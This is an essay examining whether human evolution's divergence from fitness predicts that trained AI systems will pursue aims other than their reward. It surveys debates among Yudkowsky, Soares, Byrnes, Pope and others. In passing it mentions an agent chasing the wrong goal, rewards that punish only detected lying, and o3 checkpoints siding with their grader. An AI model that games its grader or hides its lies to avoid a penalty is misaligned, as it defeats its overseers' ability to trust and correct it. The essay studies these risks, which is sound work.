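Mallen and Shlegeris try to infer an AI's likely motives from the details of its training. An older argument starts from human evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains by favoring those that increased fitness, yet people mostly care about things other than fitness. AI training might similarly produce systems that mostly care about things other than reward.

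An early version of the comparison between evolution and AI training appears in *Read the Sequences*, a collection of essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines an "Evolution Fairy" who cares only about how many copies each gene leaves, and asks why she would create people who invent condoms. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, says that perhaps the most explicit discussion is in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). That paper distinguishes a base optimiser, such as gradient descent, from a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. The model's goal may not be the one its training rewarded.

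Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both used the argument in 2022, and they gave it a chapter in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* uses the comparison with evolution to warn against expecting selection for friendly AIs to produce friendly AIs. When a Clearer Thinking interviewer asked Soares why mostly helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope, he answered with the same comparison.

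The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans can now understand inclusive fitness, but they don't make it their goal.
3. Training selects AI models for a score in much the same way.
4. A capable model may therefore pursue something other than its score.

### The weak and strong conclusions

This conclusion is only that aims can diverge. The title of the 2025 book expresses a much stronger one, that the aims of powerful AIs will diverge from what people want, and by enough to cause a catastrophe.

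Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, makes two claims and asks people to debate them separately. The first is that humans don't aim at fitness. To show this, he proposes a deal in which you die now and something made from your atoms devotes itself to spreading your genes, which a real fitness maximiser would accept at once. He agrees that people care a great deal about having children, so their values include something close to fitness. His second, stronger claim is that if an AI's aims included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be very good. A slight mismatch between two aims can become large when a powerful agent pursues one of them to an extreme. *The Standard Analogy* gives the example of parental love, which is less closely tied to fitness in industrial societies because parents have more ways to put their children's wellbeing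 first.

A commenter on Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) says nearly everyone agrees that a learner trained on some reward could come to want that reward, but won't necessarily. The commenter thinks people disagree about how likely the learner is to fail catastrophically if its makers take no special care. They think Soares would say about 90 per cent, and suggest 50 per cent for the kind of AI they expect. They refuse to give a figure for learning algorithms in general, and don't think human evolution can be used to estimate one.

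This seems right, because one case of divergence shows that divergence is possible, but not how often it happens or how bad it gets. The CoinRun agent that ran to the right without collecting its coin is also such a case, and it comes from AI training. The human case adds to this evidence because people can read about fitness in a textbook and still not pursue it, whereas a sceptic can say that the CoinRun agent was too simple to understand what its training rewarded.

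### Whether fitness was the target

Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that evolution did not really optimise humans for fitness, because selection favours particular traits and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 36 with two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 with one copy and 16 with none. If the breeder mates all the moths with two copies, 36 of those with one and 8 of those with none, the light variant's share of the gene copies rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. It would be odd to say that the breeder selected for fitness, because the breeder selected for paleness and the variant's fitness only measures how strong that selection was.

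The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a poison along with its antidote. Once they have killed their rivals, selection favours bacteria that stop making the poison, then those that also stop making the antidote, until the poison becomes useful again. Sotala concludes that evolution gave humans a mixture of drives, which they still follow. An AI trained on one unchanging criterion should therefore stick to it more reliably than humans stick to fitness.

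Critics replied that reinforcement learning can be just as changeable. When a Go program plays against other learning programs, a trick may earn reward only until its opponents learn to counter it. Sotala answered that the program's reward always pushes it towards winning, whereas selection on the bacteria reverses direction. But this compares the goal of Go with a trait of bacteria. Training can favour a Go tactic and later disfavour it, as selection does with the poison, even though the program is always rewarded for winning. A better contrast is that the Go program has a fitness function, which scores its games, and the bacteria have none.

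*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises a related objection, that evolution isn't a person and has no goals. But the argument relies on only two facts, that human drives exist because of their effects on ancestral reproduction and that none of them is a drive to maximise fitness.

Sotala also argues that people still want most of what evolution selected them to want. In one 2022 poll, only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted them. One critic noted that a man can father hundreds of children through sperm banks at little cost, yet almost nobody tries. Sotala replied that human drives evolved before sperm banks existed, so we shouldn't expect a drive to use them. That is true, but it also supports the argument from evolution, because it means selection produced behaviour that suited the conditions of the time rather than a commitment to fitness that would carry over to new conditions.

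Some drives, such as curiosity and the fear of death, hardly specify any behaviour, so they can lead people to do something entirely new. Another critic gave the example of eradicating smallpox, which Sotala thought people in ancient times would have understood as an aim and might have cheered. If AIs change in the same way, their later aims should at least be recognisable from their earlier ones. This is reassuring only if training gave them good initial aims.

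### Two ways to match evolution with training

The argument compares natural selection to gradient descent. Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write to train a model. Learning during a person's life then corresponds to training, and the brain's inborn rewards correspond to the reward function. Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes the reward function as a tiny part of the code with a massive influence on the result.

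| In humans | If evolution corresponds to training | If a lifetime corresponds to training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers designing the learner |
| Fitness | The training score | What the engineers hope for |
| Genome | The model's weights | The training code |
| Pain, hunger and pleasure | Drives that the model acquired in training | The reward function |
| Learning during life | Learning while in use | Training |
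| Predicted aims | Things that went with a high score in training | Things the model learned to value from its own rewards and experience |
| Where to expect a mismatch | Between the score and the model's aims | Between the engineers' hopes and the reward function, and between the reward and the model's aims |

Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, uses the lifetime comparison to reject the argument. Modern brains learn from birth in modern surroundings, so ancient and modern people are like two separate training runs, not one trained model moved to a new setting. Similarly, if two genetically identical mice grow up in different cages, and a tone predicts sugar in one and a light does in the other, they will come to value different signals. This difference is not a failure to generalise. A model that behaves well in training and badly in use is a different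 problem, and Pope thinks human history gives no example of it.

This is a good objection to treating modern life as "deployment". But fitness was missing from the brain's reward function in both ancestral and modern environments, so a designer who wanted people to maximise fitness would have chosen the wrong rewards. Adults also encounter inventions that didn't exist when they were growing up, which is closer to deployment than to training from scratch.

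Pope goes further and argues that once we know what caused a failure in evolution, and know that AI training lacks that cause, evolution has nothing more to teach us about AI. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope's standard is reasonable for the strong conclusion, because the severity of a failure depends on its causes. But the weak conclusion relies on a cause that AI training shares with evolution, namely that selection for results doesn't distinguish between aims that produce the same results.

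In 2021 Byrnes expected engineers to design an advanced AI's learning algorithm themselves and use automated search only to adjust settings such as the number of layers. Today's language models partly fit this description. Engineers wrote the training algorithm, but gradient descent produced the mechanisms a model uses to reason, and engineers can't easily interpret them. Models can also learn within a conversation while their weights stay fixed, like the lever-pulling network described earlier. Each comparison therefore explains part of how a language model comes to behave as it does.

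### A designer who comes back

The lifetime comparison also allows for unpleasant surprises. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago. She wanted each of them to roughly maximize their own inclusive fitness, but she couldn't make them want fitness itself. Instead she gave them a powerful learning algorithm, an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar, tested them in Africa, and then left.

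In the thought experiment, Ev, the designer of human drives, returns in 2025 to find people exploring video-game worlds from their sofas and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Sotala would point out that these drives all still work. But people kept inventing things to do, which changed the conditions in which she had tested the drives. Byrnes thinks engineers could likewise write an AI's entire reward function and still be surprised by the goals the AI developed once it could invent technology.

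Unlike Ev, who didn't check on humans for 100,000 years, developers can test a model before release, look inside it and supervise it while it works. Byrnes agrees that supervision makes a big difference, but he is less confident in tests before release, because they can't cover ideas the AI hasn't had yet. He also doubts that people will stay closely involved as AIs work out more for themselves. The human case can't settle these questions, because nobody was supervising.

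### Whether human numbers count as success

Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species, judging by something like the number of copies of their genes. Evolution produced a powerful new kind of learner that was enormously successful when measured by fitness. He thinks it doesn't matter that individuals use contraception or prefer other things to reproducing. In his view, evolution would have failed if it had produced a species that became too intelligent to bother having children and died out.

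Commenters objected that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, not large populations. Such a gene can spread to every member of a population even as the population shrinks, much as defectors take over in the donation game while the average payoff falls. Cannell correctly replied that selection also acts between groups and species, but his critics think it is much weaker there.

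Whether humans count as a success depends on the measure:

| Measure | Humans so far |
|---|---|
| Survival of the species | Success |
| Number of people | Enormous success |
| Each person's share of later generations' genes, compared with what they could achieve | Most people fall far short |
| Survival of human DNA in the distant future | Unknown |

Cannell says that any reasonable measure gives the same answer, but the measure in the third row gives a different one. One of his critics adds that no search can fail if we take whatever it produced to be its goal. The same problem affects predictions about the future. People might one day replace DNA with another molecule, or copy their minds into computers. Whether Ev would regard this as a triumph or a disaster depends on exactly what she wanted, which we can't determine from human history so far.

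*Are humans misaligned with evolution* includes the point that genes can spread widely without giving people the goal of spreading them. Similarly, an AI model could serve its developers well without sharing their exact aims. This is a fair reply to the claim that every difference in aims leads to disaster. However, humans are only one example. Cannell argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we would expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants. We have found none, but he admits this could be because intelligence like ours is rare.

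### Evolving networks that learn

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution and learning as separate processes. Each network inherited its starting weights and then trained by gradient descent. The networks that scored best after training reproduced. Their offspring inherited the parents' starting weights, with small random changes, so nothing a parent learned passed directly to its offspring.

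One task was to learn facts about a set of items, such as that a canary can fly. A network that had not evolved needed 1,597 rounds of training on average to reach the required accuracy. After 4,000 generations of evolution, a network needed only 148. Evolution made the networks learn faster, but they were no better at the task before training, and their errors at that stage sometimes increased over the generations.

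On a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 steps before training, compared with 7 for untrained networks. Their movements still matched those of fully trained networks more often than chance. Midler and Pan Vazquez reported faster learning only for the facts task, where the networks had evolved and trained on the same facts. The evolved network took exactly 148 rounds every time, which suggests that the repeated tests started from the same weights, so they don't show how much separate runs of evolution would differ.

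The experiment supports part of the lifetime comparison, because evolution shaped the learner and training did the learning. It also shows why engineers rarely work this way: with 100 networks in each generation and 100 rounds of training for each network, evolution used about 40 million rounds to save fewer than 1,500. But the results provide little evidence about aims, because the networks had no reward function of their own to evolve, and evolution and training used the same measure of success. Singh and colleagues' animals that evolved a reward for opening boxes are more relevant, because their reward differed from their fitness.

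### Feedback, foresight and training data

A brain gets far more feedback than a genome does. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Pope uses this to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly once people could build on one another's knowledge. AI developers already put most of their computing into training the model itself, so he sees no similar untapped source of sudden progress.

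Gradient descent also adjusts every weight directly, which evolution can't do to the connections in a brain. This gives developers far more control over what a model does in training, but it doesn't help them choose between two aims that would earn the same training score. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference may even make matters worse. "Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species", their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that gradient descent can reach a much wider range of solutions than evolution could. Honesty and friendship solved particular problems for early humans, and most other evolved animals solved theirs differently. An AI trained in the same environment as humans might therefore find its own solutions.

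Unlike evolution, developers can also plan ahead. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder can notice a bad trait early and stop selecting for it. Still, a horse bred for speed doesn't necessarily want to win races, so the weak conclusion applies to breeding too. Breeders can also select only on what they observe. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying are the same reward function, because the penalty can apply only when someone detects the lie.

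The biggest difference may be that language models read about the goal before anyone rewards them for pursuing it. Early humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so evolution could not have selected people for wanting it. One critic objects that early humans did understand grandchildren, a good substitute for fitness, and evolution still didn't make grandchildren their overriding aim. In Byrnes's summary, Pope and Beren Millidge hold a more hopeful view, that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, someone who has no idea how to make a deadly plague can still be firmly against making one. On this view, a model could learn such preferences from people and apply them to things that nobody yet knows how to do.

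People who learn about fitness rarely start pursuing it, so understanding a goal is not enough to make someone adopt it. But people learn about fitness after their values have begun to form, whereas a language model is trained on text about kindness, honesty and graders before reinforcement learning begins. The o3 experiments, in which later checkpoints sided more strongly with their grader, suggest that this order matters. At least for models like o3, developers have less reason to expect a model to be as indifferent to its grader as people are to fitness, and more reason to worry about whether the grader rewards what they want.
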